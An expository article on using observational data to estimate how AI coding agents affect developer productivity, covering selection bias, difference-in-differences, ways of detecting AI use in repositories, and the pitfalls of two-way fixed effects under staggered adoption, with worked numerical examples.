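# Causal inference from observational data on the effects of AI coding agents

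## Why comparing AI users with non-users misleads

Causal inference from observational data tries to measure the effect of something that nobody assigned at random. Research on AI in software development depends on it because programmers and companies mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI, when to start and what to use it for. A coding agent is an AI system that goes beyond suggesting the next line. It edits files, runs commands and carries out programming tasks over several steps. Coding agents spread quickly from 2025 onwards, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. Estimates of the effect on output vary widely, even among studies with direct records of who used AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports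 that results from such studies range from a few percent more merged code to over 60% more. Differences in tools, workplaces and choices of comparison probably each explain part of that range.

### How developers work, and where AI comes in

A repository holds the files of a software project. A developer saves a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. A pull request proposes merging one or more commits into the project. Other developers review the code, ask for corrections, and accept or refuse it. Now and then the maintainers package the project as a numbered release for people to install. GitHub, the largest platform for hosting repositories, keeps a dated public record of these steps for open projects, so researchers often count them.

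Measures of output are not interchangeable, so a percentage gain means little without knowing what was measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found a far larger rise in commits than in releases. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research literature, of which a single study typically uses five.

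The tools also differ in how much they do on their own. Autocomplete proposes the next few lines as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first such product to reach a wide public. From early 2025, agents could work on a whole task while the developer watched, either in the code editor (Cursor, Copilot's agent mode) or on the command line (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex). Autonomous agents need less supervision. With GitHub's, released in May 2025, a developer assigns a task and the agent works on a cloud machine until it has a draft pull request ready. Demirer and colleagues note that the line between supervised and autonomous agents has blurred, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way.

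### Potential outcomes and selection bias

The effect of AI on a developer in a given month is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the number of pull requests she would complete with AI and Y(0) is the number she would complete without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. Nobody can observe the difference between them, because in that month she either used AI or did not.

Averages over groups are more tractable. Let D = 1 mark the adopters and D = 0 everyone else, and let E stand for the mean within the group named after the bar. The average effect on the treated (ATT) is the mean difference between what adopters did and what they would have done without adopting:

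ATT = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]

The second term is a counterfactual, so it appears in no dataset. A plain comparison puts the non-adopters' mean in its place and computes E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]. Subtracting the missing term and adding it back changes nothing in total, but it splits the gap into two parts:

raw gap = ATT + ( E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] )

The part in round brackets is selection bias, which is how much the two groups would differ if neither had AI. It can be positive or negative (Jakiela, 2025, *Selection Bias*). If keen, fast developers adopt first, the raw gap overstates the effect of the agents. If managers give agents to the teams that are furthest behind, the gap understates the effect and may even be negative when the agents help. A bigger sample makes the estimate of the raw gap more precise but does not reduce the bias.

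The ATT covers only adopters. A company deciding whether to buy licences for everybody may care more about the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of giving people a tool, whether or not they use it. Suppose a firm gives an agent to 100 engineers, 40 of them use it, and each of those 40 completes five more pull requests a month as a result. The ATT is five, and the intent-to-treat effect is two, the average gain over all 100 engineers. Both figures are correct, but people often quote one as if it were the other.

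### Four ways the comparison goes wrong

A confounder is something that affects both whether a unit uses AI and the outcome being measured. The most obvious is how productive a developer already was. At the mid-sized software company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they used the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern at Microsoft when its engineers gained access to Copilot's command-line agent. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. Engineers who had already used Copilot in the editor for 60 or more days had 83% higher odds. The strongest predictor was use by colleagues. The odds were 216% higher where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level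 manager already used the agent. Adoption therefore clusters in particular parts of the company, which may also differ from the rest in other ways. The busiest engineers also had 31% higher odds of continuing to use the tool after trying it, so comparing steady users with people who stopped would be misleading too.

Comparing each developer with her own past removes these lasting differences, but timing remains a problem. People tend to pick up a new tool when they are starting something, and their output would have risen that month anyway. To measure this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran their analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. In the first week after adoption, commits were 137% above the earlier average for GitHub Pro and 413% above it for Docker, measured against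 matched developers. The GitHub Pro effect then faded to nothing, while Docker's settled at about 23%, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker. A jump in the first weeks after someone installs an AI agent is therefore very weak evidence about the agent. Timing also distorts week-to-week comparisons among established users, because a deadline can raise both Copilot use and pull requests. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, call the raw weekly comparison uninformative for that reason.

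Other changes also happen while engineers are adopting the tools. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company in He and colleagues' study told engineers to use AI to help double their merged pull requests within twelve months. During the same period, new AI models came out, and the share of pull requests with automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. Everyone received the order on the same date, so its direct effect can't be separated from the effects of other company-wide changes that month. Comparing adopters with colleagues who did not adopt can help account for changes that affected everyone, but not for a shock that affected only adopters. In an example from Murphy-Hill and colleagues, adopters disproportionately work on a product that happens to ship just after the agents arrive.

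Finally, comparing pull requests instead of people also misleads, because people give AI different work than they keep for themselves. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents and found that maintainers accepted 82.1% of those that changed documentation and 66.1% of those that added features. If two agents both had exactly these rates, but one received four documentation tasks for every feature and the other the reverse, their overall acceptance rates would be 79% and 69% despite equal ability. The real data contain a reversal of this sort, in which Codex had a much higher acceptance rate than the agent Devin overall (77.9% against 61.6%) but a lower one on pull requests about tests (59.6% against 64.7%).

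Comparisons between agents' and people's pull requests need the same caution. In the data of *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), maintainers merged 76.80% of agents' pull requests and 82.82% of people's, but the agents did relatively more documentation and testing, while people did more build and routine maintenance work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that developers delegate the tasks that call for new tests, which would explain why agent-supported pull requests add tests more often, but nobody has tested this explanation. Sorting by task type, as Pinna and colleagues do, helps, but a "bug fix" can be a corrected typo or a week of investigation, and developers know which it is when they choose what to delegate.

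### The two-group difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is the change among adopters minus the change among a comparison group over the same period. Here is an invented example, in pull requests per developer per month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 27 | +7 |
| Others | 12 | 15 | +3 |

The gap of 12 between adopters and non-adopters in the later period includes the lead of 8 that adopters had from the start. The adopters' own rise of 7 includes whatever raised both groups. Subtracting the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change gives 7 − 3 = 4.

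That 4 is the ATT only under an assumption about something nobody saw. Parallel trends is the assumption that, without AI, adopters would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group. With Y(0) again meaning output without AI, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, state it as:

E[Y(0) after | D = 1] − E[Y(0) before | D = 1] = E[Y(0) after | D = 0] − E[Y(0) before | D = 0]

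In the example, adopters would have gone from 20 to 23 without AI. The effect is 27 − 23 = 4, the selection bias is 23 − 15 = 8, and the two add up to the raw gap of 12. Roth and Sant'Anna also assume that the treatment has no effect before it starts. A developer who puts off a tedious job until her licence arrives violates this assumption, because the delay makes her "before" figure too low.

A stable lead in productivity does not by itself bias the estimate, and shocks that affect both groups equally cancel out. He and colleagues illustrate this with a company where everyone responds to a target by splitting work into smaller pieces, which raises pull request counts by 10% in one month. Only an adopter's increase beyond that 10% enters the estimate. They also name two ways the assumption can fail. Adopters may already have been improving faster, which several months of earlier data can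 reveal. Or the most eager developers may adopt AI and start working longer hours in the same month, which earlier data cannot reveal. The burst of activity around adoption is an example of this second problem.

### Levels and logs

Another weakness of parallel trends is that "the same amount" could mean the same number of pull requests or the same percentage. In the example, the others gained 3 pull requests, which was also a gain of 25%.

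If trends are parallel in levels, adopters without AI would have matched the non-adopters' increase of 3 and reached 20 + 3 = 23. Their actual 27 is 17% higher. If trends are parallel in logarithms, where equal differences mean equal ratios, adopters would have matched the non-adopters' 25% growth and reached 20 × 1.25 = 25, so 27 is only 8% higher. Switching from levels to logarithms cuts the estimated gain by about half, even though the data and design are the same.

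Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that if parallel trends holds in levels, it will generally fail in logs, and vice versa. Roth and Sant'Anna show that it holds under every order-preserving rescaling of the outcome if and only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, Y(0), and not just its mean, shifts in parallel in the two groups. This happens in essentially three cases: adoption was as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes in each group stays the same over time, or the population is a mixture of people of these two sorts. Developers who choose their own tools while output is rising do not clearly fit any of these cases. Data can sometimes reject the condition, but failing to reject it does not establish it, so researchers have to justify the scale on which they assume parallel trends.

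The two calculations disagree most when the groups start far apart. If the non-adopters had also begun at 20 and risen to 23, both calculations would have put the adopters' counterfactual output at 23. This is one reason to match adopters with non-adopters whose earlier output was similar.

To measure proportional changes, He and colleagues take logs of monthly pull requests, which forces them to drop months with none. They check the result with a Poisson model, a regression for counts that also measures proportional changes but keeps the zeros. Demirer and colleagues instead divide each developer's output by her own average before adoption. This measures the average of the developers' percentage gains, which can differ from the percentage gain in their combined output. In an example from their paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average of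 the two percentage gains is 55%, but the pair's combined output rises by 11%.

### What randomised trials leave open

Random assignment removes selection bias because, on average, it gives both groups the same Y(0). Cunningham stresses in *Unconfoundedness* that the way people come to be treated is what removes the bias, and that a statistical model alone cannot.

Some researchers have run randomised trials, but those with working developers are small and soon out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for the trial behind Becker and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), and 57 for the next one. By then many developers did not want to give up AI for half their tasks. In an update on the second trial, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers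 it surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which leaves out work where AI may help most. Selection therefore affected both who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time they logged for any one task unreliable. Trials with set tasks avoid the selection problem, but del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues found in *AI and jobs* (2025) that over 70% of experimental studies of generative AI used simple, well-defined tasks. Heilman and colleagues argue that inside a company where everyone already has the tools, taking them away from a random group would measure the effect of losing a tool instead of the benefit of having one. A trial that times single tasks over a few months also cannot show whether a project ships more releases, accumulates maintenance problems or exhausts its reviewers.

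Researchers who cannot randomise look for a better substitute for the missing Y(0). Staggered difference-in-differences extends the two-group comparison to developers or projects that start using AI on different dates, with estimators that avoid using earlier adopters as untreated controls. Synthetic control compares adopters with a weighted combination of non-adopters, chosen to track the adopters' outcomes before they started. An instrument is something that changes AI use and affects the outcome only through that use, such as a nudge that reaches some developers and not others. Eligibility thresholds for free or early access allow a comparison of people just above and just below them. When a provider or government suddenly cuts off a tool, AI use changes on a date that the developers did not choose.

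## How researchers detect AI use and date its start

To compare adopters with non-adopters before and after adoption, researchers must know who started using AI and when. Open-source developers rarely announce either, so researchers search for traces that the tools leave. The search's precision is the share of detected users who really use AI, and researchers can measure it by checking a sample of detections by hand. Its recall is the share of real users whom it detects, which is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the users who left no trace.

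### Configuration files and commits

Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or copilot-instructions.md for Copilot. Once someone commits the file, the project's history shows that at least one person set up the agent and when. Studies of Cursor have used the commit date of its .cursorrules file as the adoption date. The file does not show whether anyone then used the agent. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file. In 63.6% of these projects, at least one commit also carried Claude's signature. The rest may have dropped the agent, or may use it without adding the signature.

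Searching for agent files also misses people who keep their instructions private. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the shared repository. File names and their uses also change. Cursor moved from a single .cursorrules file to a .cursor directory, and AGENTS.md, which began as a file for Codex, now serves many agents. A search that relies on old conventions will miss new adopters or credit them to the wrong tool.

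Signatures in commits are better evidence of use. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author. Other agents appear as the commit's author or add a suffix to the developer's name. The co-author line can also identify the model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found that the model named in a pull request matched the one named in its commits in 96% to 99% of 200 cases. A signature does not show how much of the code the developer wrote or corrected.

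Developers can turn off the signatures that agents add to commits, and some write instructions that forbid the agent to sign. Some projects also squash all the commits in a pull request into one when merging, which can erase a signature. Robbes and colleagues found no traces of agents in the commits of more than 40% of the projects that showed other signs of them. Tools that work inside the editor are especially hard to detect. In data from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects but its signature in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

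They also checked 495 detections by hand, with these results for precision:

| Signal | October 2025 data | April 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix or name pattern in the author field | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | not checked | 92.0% |

Each figure is based on fewer than 100 items. Part of the improvement for message text came from correcting a faulty search pattern for one agent, Replit. Some false positives in the author field were people named Claude.

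A detection method can be precise and still miss most AI use. Searching for agents' own accounts produced no false positives, but for Claude Code it found only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits that the combined methods detected, and that total is itself a minimum.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents. By February 21, 2026, 12.08% of the projects had agent files, and another 11.51% had traces only in their commits. The paper estimates overall adoption at 22.20% to 28.66%. A study that relied on files alone would have counted the commit-only projects as non-adopters, and they would have made up about 13% of its control group.

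### Pull requests and the AIDev dataset

Some agents open pull requests themselves. AIDev, the best-known collection of these pull requests, covers Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the original version, which had 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the current version, which has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers. A curated subset adds reviews, comments and related material for 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) reports the same totals. Collection ended in July 2025, so AIDev doesn't show how people have used agents since then.

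*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists the signals that the AIDev dataset relies on: agents' accounts, commit metadata and labels that the agent companies' platforms attach to pull requests. Labels are convenient, but their use varies widely. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they found about 2.3 million matches for the Codex label and 1,900 for the general label "ai-generated". They found no widely used label for most agents. They checked their signals by hand to remove those with many false positives, but they don't give an error rate for labels.

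Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, use exact rules to identify agents' pull requests in a sample of Python projects from AIDev. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they look for branches (separate lines of work) whose names begin with the agent's name. They identify Devin by its account and Claude Code by its co-author line in the pull request's description. They count a pull request as human if its author is not a bot and it has none of these signs. They therefore count agent-written code as human if a developer removes the signs and opens the pull request herself.

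An agent's share of AIDev depends heavily on whether its work arrives through pull requests or direct commits. Codex, which submits pull requests, accounts for 87% of the dataset, while Claude Code, whose users mostly commit directly, accounts for 0.6%. For the months that AIDev covers, Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, 79% of which are missing from AIDev. Their search of commits found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories.

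Pull requests and commits also contain different kinds of work. Devin both opens pull requests and commits directly. New features made up 45% of the pull requests that Khosravani and Mockus could classify and 21% of the commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The choice of record therefore affects which kind of work Devin appears to do most.

Merge rates also depend on workflow. Codex users tend to refine a change in private before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public. Robbes and colleagues cite figures from October 2025 in which 86.6% of Codex pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot pull requests were merged. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%.

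### Classifiers that recognise AI-written code

A classifier can find AI-written code that carries no signature. The best-known example is in *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). They took Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed, and added some later human-written examples. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. This gave them human and AI code that did much the same things. The classifier they trained on it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, which means that a random AI-written function from the test data gets a higher AI score than a random human-written one 96% of the time.

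They applied the classifier to 5 million functions from 160,097 developers and corrected the results for its known errors. The 2025 preprint by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues gives the method. Let d be the share of functions that the classifier flags, s the share of AI-written functions that it catches, f the share of human functions that it flags by mistake, and y the true share of AI-written functions. Then:

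d = sy + f(1 − y), so y = (d − f) / (s − f)

For example, if s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a classifier flags 34% of functions, the true share is (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 30%. For American developers at the end of 2024, the corrected share was 29%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models, although retraining helped. The data cover only open-source Python and end before most coding agents came out. This kind of classifier also misses cases where AI explains code or helps plan a change that a person then writes.

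Daniotti and colleagues then asked whether developers produce more when they use more AI. They used two-way fixed effects, a regression with a separate intercept for each unit and each period, here developers and quarters:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer intercept + quarter intercept + error

The developer intercepts absorb lasting differences between people, and the quarter intercepts absorb changes that affect everyone. β therefore reflects whether a developer commits more in the quarters when AI writes more of her code. The published version reports that moving from no AI to a 29% share is associated with 3.6% more commits. The figure is 6.2% for senior developers, and the effect is not statistically significant for early-career developers.

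Fixed effects do not remove the problem of timing, since a new project can raise both a developer's commits and her use of AI. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design is not optimised for identifying causal effects. They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on data from before 2022, when almost all the code the classifier flagged must have been written by humans and no effect should exist. The flagged share had no statistically significant relationship with commits. This is some evidence that the classifier does not simply mistake the style of busy developers for AI, but it does not address the new-project problem, because hardly anyone had AI to start using at that time.

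Measurement error probably makes the estimate too small. Daniotti and colleagues calculate each developer's AI share from a moving window of only eight functions, so the share is noisy, and random noise in an explanatory variable biases its coefficient towards zero. The estimated effect grew when they averaged over more functions, as expected if noise had been reducing it. The effects in the published version are also substantially larger after correction for measurement error. Confounding could still make the corrected estimates too high.

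### Telemetry and company records

Companies can often avoid inferring AI use from public traces by using telemetry, meaning logs that record who used a tool, when and how much. For their study of command-line agents at Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had these logs and a list of the engineers who could have adopted Copilot's agent. They could therefore distinguish engineers who had never opened it from those who had used it without leaving a public trace.

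But logs cover only the tools that produce them. Microsoft's engineers had already had other forms of Copilot for several years, including an agent mode in the editor, so a "non-adopter" of the command-line agents could be a regular AI user. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding those agents to the tools people already had. Company logs can also miss personal subscriptions. A company can instead ask developers to label their own AI-assisted work, but Daniotti and colleagues warn that people may under-report AI use, especially at work, to avoid being judged.

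### How misclassification dilutes an effect

Suppose that nobody uses AI at first. Later, a share a of the supposed adopters and a share c of the supposed non-adopters start using it. AI raises every user's output by the same amount t. Without it, average output in both groups would have changed by g, as parallel trends requires. Then:

change among supposed adopters = g + at

change among supposed non-adopters = g + ct

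difference-in-differences = (a − c)t

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.3, a true effect of 20% appears as 0.5 × 20% = 10%. Researchers who knew a and c could divide the estimate by a − c to recover the 20%, but this would also double the margin of error.

Among open-source projects, 63.6% of those with a Claude file also have Claude commits (a), and 13% of those without agent files have traces of agents in their commits (c). With these figures, a − c is about 0.5, so the estimated effect would be about half the true effect. This is only an illustration, because both shares are minimums and they come from different samples.

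The formula changes if the effect of AI varies between users. Hidden users may use AI only occasionally, in which case they bias the comparison less. If 80% of the supposed adopters are genuine users who gain 20%, and 30% of the comparison group are hidden users who gain 5%, the estimate is 0.8 × 20% − 0.3 × 5% = 14.5%. Confounding can also push an estimate up while misclassification pulls it down, so a study with poor detection does not necessarily understate the benefits of AI.

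### Hidden use among controls

As AI use spreads, hidden users make up a growing share of any control group of developers or projects without traces of AI. Suppose that half of all projects that use AI leave a trace. When 20 projects out of 100 use AI, the 10 visible adopters are excluded from the control group, and 10 hidden adopters remain among the other 90, or 11%. When 60 projects use AI, 30 hidden adopters remain among 70 controls, or 43%. Real adoption has been rising quickly. Robbes and colleagues estimated it at 15% to 19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025 and 22.20% to 28.66% in February 2026.

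A growing c can make a steady benefit seem to wear off. If a stays at 0.8 and the true effect at 20%, the estimate falls from 14% when c is 0.1 to 10% when c is 0.3 and 6% when c is 0.5. A researcher could easily attribute this decline to fading novelty, even though every user still gains 20%. To limit hidden use, some researchers take their controls from a year earlier, but then they have to separate the effect of AI from other differences between the two years.

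### When the recorded start date is wrong

An event study is a set of estimates, one for each period before and after adoption, usually measured against the last period before adoption. Suppose AI raises a group's output from 100 commits a month to 120 in January, but the developers do not add a configuration file, which marks the recorded start, until March. Output in the control group stays flat. An event study with February as its baseline compares 120 with 120 and finds no effect from March onwards. It also shows output 20 commits lower in December and earlier, so the adopters seem to have been improving before they had AI. The late start date therefore produces what looks like a failure of parallel trends. If the delay varies between developers, the estimates show a gradual rise instead of a sudden jump. Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out the last few months before the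 recorded start and using an earlier baseline.

The estimated start date can also be too early. Someone may copy a configuration file from a template long before anyone uses the agent, which would make the benefit look delayed.

Dating adoption by the first agent-signed commit creates a further problem when commits are also the outcome, because recorded adoption always falls in a month with commits. One project in Khosravani and Mockus's data had no commits for five months, 20 in the month before it adopted the agent OpenHands, 129 in the month after, and then none for four months. The agent may have made that burst possible, or its adoption may have coincided with new work. Khosravani and Mockus present such patterns as descriptions, not as estimates of an effect.

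Some projects have no period before AI use. In a random sample of 100 projects with a Copilot file, Khosravani and Mockus found one cluster that added it within six days of the first commit and another that added it years later. Of 28 OpenHands projects they examined, 19 adopted the agent within 30 days of the project's creation. Before-and-after studies have to leave out such projects, so they cannot measure how agents affect people starting new projects.

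### First trace and regular use

The first trace of agent use shows that someone tried an agent, but not that it became part of her work. In their analysis of who adopts Copilot's command-line agent, Murphy-Hill and colleagues count an engineer as having tried it when she first opens it, and as having kept it if she uses it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting then. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the command-line agent, but their odds of keeping it were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who had not.

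Counting everyone from the first trace measures what happens, on average, after people try an agent, including those who give up. This is close to an intent-to-treat effect. Counting only regular users measures what happens to people who make the agent part of their routine. This estimate will usually be larger, partly because these people use the agent more and partly because of selection, since busy engineers are more likely to keep using it. If a study dates adoption from the day someone qualifies as a regular user, up to two weeks of AI use end up in the "before" period.

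## Difference-in-differences when adoption dates differ

Software projects were adopting new tools on different dates long before coding agents, and researchers used those dates to study what the tools did. Much of this work concerned continuous integration, a service that builds and tests a project automatically whenever someone submits a change. A common design was the interrupted time series, which compares each project with its own earlier trend. *GitHub Actions* (2022) applied it to GitHub's automation service, following Wessel and colleagues, who had studied code-review bots in a similar way. In simplified form, the model is:

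outcome = a + b × month + c × adopted + d × months since adoption + error

Here b is the trend before adoption, c is the jump at adoption, and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

The trend term matters because projects change as they age. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a literature review, describes a 2017 study of 77 projects in which pull requests took longer to merge as the projects matured. Continuous integration had no apparent effect on that trend, but a plain before-and-after comparison would have attributed the delay to it. Among the other studies in the review, one of 103,284 pull requests found faster merging with continuous integration, while another of 87 projects found that merging may become slower. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, examined 162,653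 pull requests and concluded that the service does not necessarily speed up the delivery of merged changes.

An interrupted time series has no comparison group. If a project adopts an agent in January, just as its volunteers return from holiday, the estimated effect of the agent also includes the effect of their return. Difference-in-differences removes changes that affect all projects equally, but when projects adopt on different dates, researchers have to decide which projects serve as controls for which.

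### The two-way regression

The traditional approach leaves that decision to a single regression with two-way fixed effects:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + τDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome of project i in month t, αᵢ is the project's intercept, βₜ is the month's intercept, and εᵢₜ is noise. Dᵢₜ is 0 before the project adopts the tool and 1 from then on. Researchers usually read τ as the average effect of the tool. The method is also popular outside software research. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) found regressions of this kind in 20% of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2012.

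*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that τ is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period difference-in-differences that the data allow. Many of these compare new adopters with projects that have not adopted, which is sound if parallel trends holds. Others compare new adopters with projects that adopted earlier, which *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls "forbidden comparisons". An earlier adopter's D stays at 1 throughout such a comparison, so the regression uses it as a control, even though the tool may still be changing its outcome.

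Two projects and three months are enough to show the damage. Suppose that only the tool changes these outcomes:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (starts in month 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late adopter (starts in month 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the tool, both projects would have stayed at 0, so the parallel trends assumption holds exactly. The effects are 1 and 3 for the early adopter and 1 for the late adopter, which average about 1.67.

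From month 1 to month 2, the early adopter gains 1 and the late adopter gains nothing, so the difference is 1, which is correct. From month 2 to month 3, the late adopter gains 1, but the early adopter, now the control, gains 2 because the tool's effect on it is growing, so the difference is 1 − 2 = −1. The regression averages the two differences and returns τ = 0, although the tool helped both adopters in every month they used it.

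The same result follows from the weights that the regression gives to each effect. To find them, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille regress D itself on the project and month intercepts and keep the residuals. When every project appears in every month, the residual is:

D − project's average D + overall average D − month's average D

For the early adopter in month 3, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/2 − 1 = −1/6. The residual is negative because the intercepts predict a D of 7/6, above its maximum of 1. The early adopter's residual in month 2 is 1/3, and the late adopter's in month 3 is 1/6. Dividing each residual by their total of 1/3 gives weights of −0.5, 1 and 0.5, so:

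τ = (1 × 1) + (−0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 0

A bigger long-run benefit pushes the estimate further below the true effect. If the early adopter had reached 5 in month 3, τ would have been −1. When effects fade, the estimate is too high. If the tool adds 3 in a project's first month and only 1 in its second, the regression returns 3 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 4, more than the tool added in any month.

The problem arises when effects change over time. Suppose instead that the early adopter gains 2 in both of its months and the late adopter gains 1. Then τ = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a sensible average of the two projects' effects. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that, for staggered adoption of a yes-or-no treatment, effects can differ between groups without causing this problem as long as each group's effect stays constant. That assumption is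 hard to defend for coding agents, since developers learn to use them, companies keep updating them, and the code the agents write may become harder to maintain.

### How serious the problem is in a given study

Adding a project that never adopts and stays at 0 changes the weights on the effects of 1, 3 and 1 to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which raises the estimate to 1. No weight is negative any more, but the largest effect gets zero weight, so the estimate is still below the true average of 1.67.

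Borusyak and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding negative weights when every project appears in every period. The number of observations of never-adopters before anyone adopts must be at least as large as the number of observations of eventual adopters that are still waiting after the first adoption. In the three-project example, both numbers are one, so the condition holds. Negative weights are therefore much less of a concern in a study with many never-adopters and a long period before the first adoption than in one where every project adopts within a year.

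Researchers can also compute the weights from the adoption dates alone. As checks, *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) recommends dropping the last periods in the data or keeping only a fixed number of periods after each adoption. Dropping month 3 from the two-project example leaves only the valid comparison, which gives 1. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille suggest dividing the size of the estimate by the standard deviation of the weights to find the smallest spread in effects at which the true average could have the opposite sign from the estimate. If that spread is small and plausible, the sign of the estimate is unreliable.

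Some econometricians think criticism of the regression is overstated. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that negative weights do not necessarily disqualify it, because parallel trends is itself at best an approximation, and objects to labels such as "forbidden". *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) argues that if effects follow the same path after adoption in every cohort (the units that adopt in the same period), the two-way regression is likely to be unbiased and considerably more precise than methods that discard more data. This argument requires a regression with a separate coefficient for each period since adoption. A single τ can be misleading even when all cohorts share the same path. In the example, both adopters gain 1 in their first month, which is consistent with a shared path, yet τ is 0.

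### The imputation estimator

Borusyak and colleagues avoid forbidden comparisons by using only untreated observations to estimate what adopters would have done without the tool. These are all the observations of never-adopters, plus those of adopters before they start. With the never-adopter added, every untreated outcome in the example is 0, so the estimator imputes 0 as the untreated outcome for each month of tool use and recovers the effects 1, 3 and 1.

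The next table uses less convenient numbers to make the steps easier to follow. The projects start at different levels, and every project's output without the tool rises by 2 in month 2 and by 1 in month 3. The effects are still 1, 3 and 1. Numbers in brackets are the imputed outcomes without the tool.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 10 | 13 (12) | 16 (13) |
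| Late adopter | 6 | 8 | 10 (9) |
| Never-adopter | 4 | 6 | 7 |

1. Fit Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + εᵢₜ to the six untreated observations. The project intercepts are 10, 6 and 4, and the month intercepts are 0, 2 and 3.
2. For each month of tool use, add the two intercepts to impute the outcome without the tool. For the early adopter in month 3, this is 10 + 3 = 13.
3. Subtract the imputed outcome from the actual one, which gives 16 − 13 = 3 for that month. Then average the estimated effects with weights that suit the question. The mean over all months of use is 1.67, and the mean in the first month of use is 1.

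This procedure separates estimating the effects from choosing how to average them, so the researcher decides how much weight each effect gets. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study the agent Cursor, with later adopters and never-adopters as controls.

The estimator needs at least one untreated observation from every adopter and from every month it covers. Once every project has adopted, nobody can separate a month's intercept from the tool's effects, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. Without the never-adopter in the example, we could estimate the early adopter's effect in month 2 but no effects in month 3. As AI use spreads, researchers will have fewer non-adopters to provide untreated observations for recent months.

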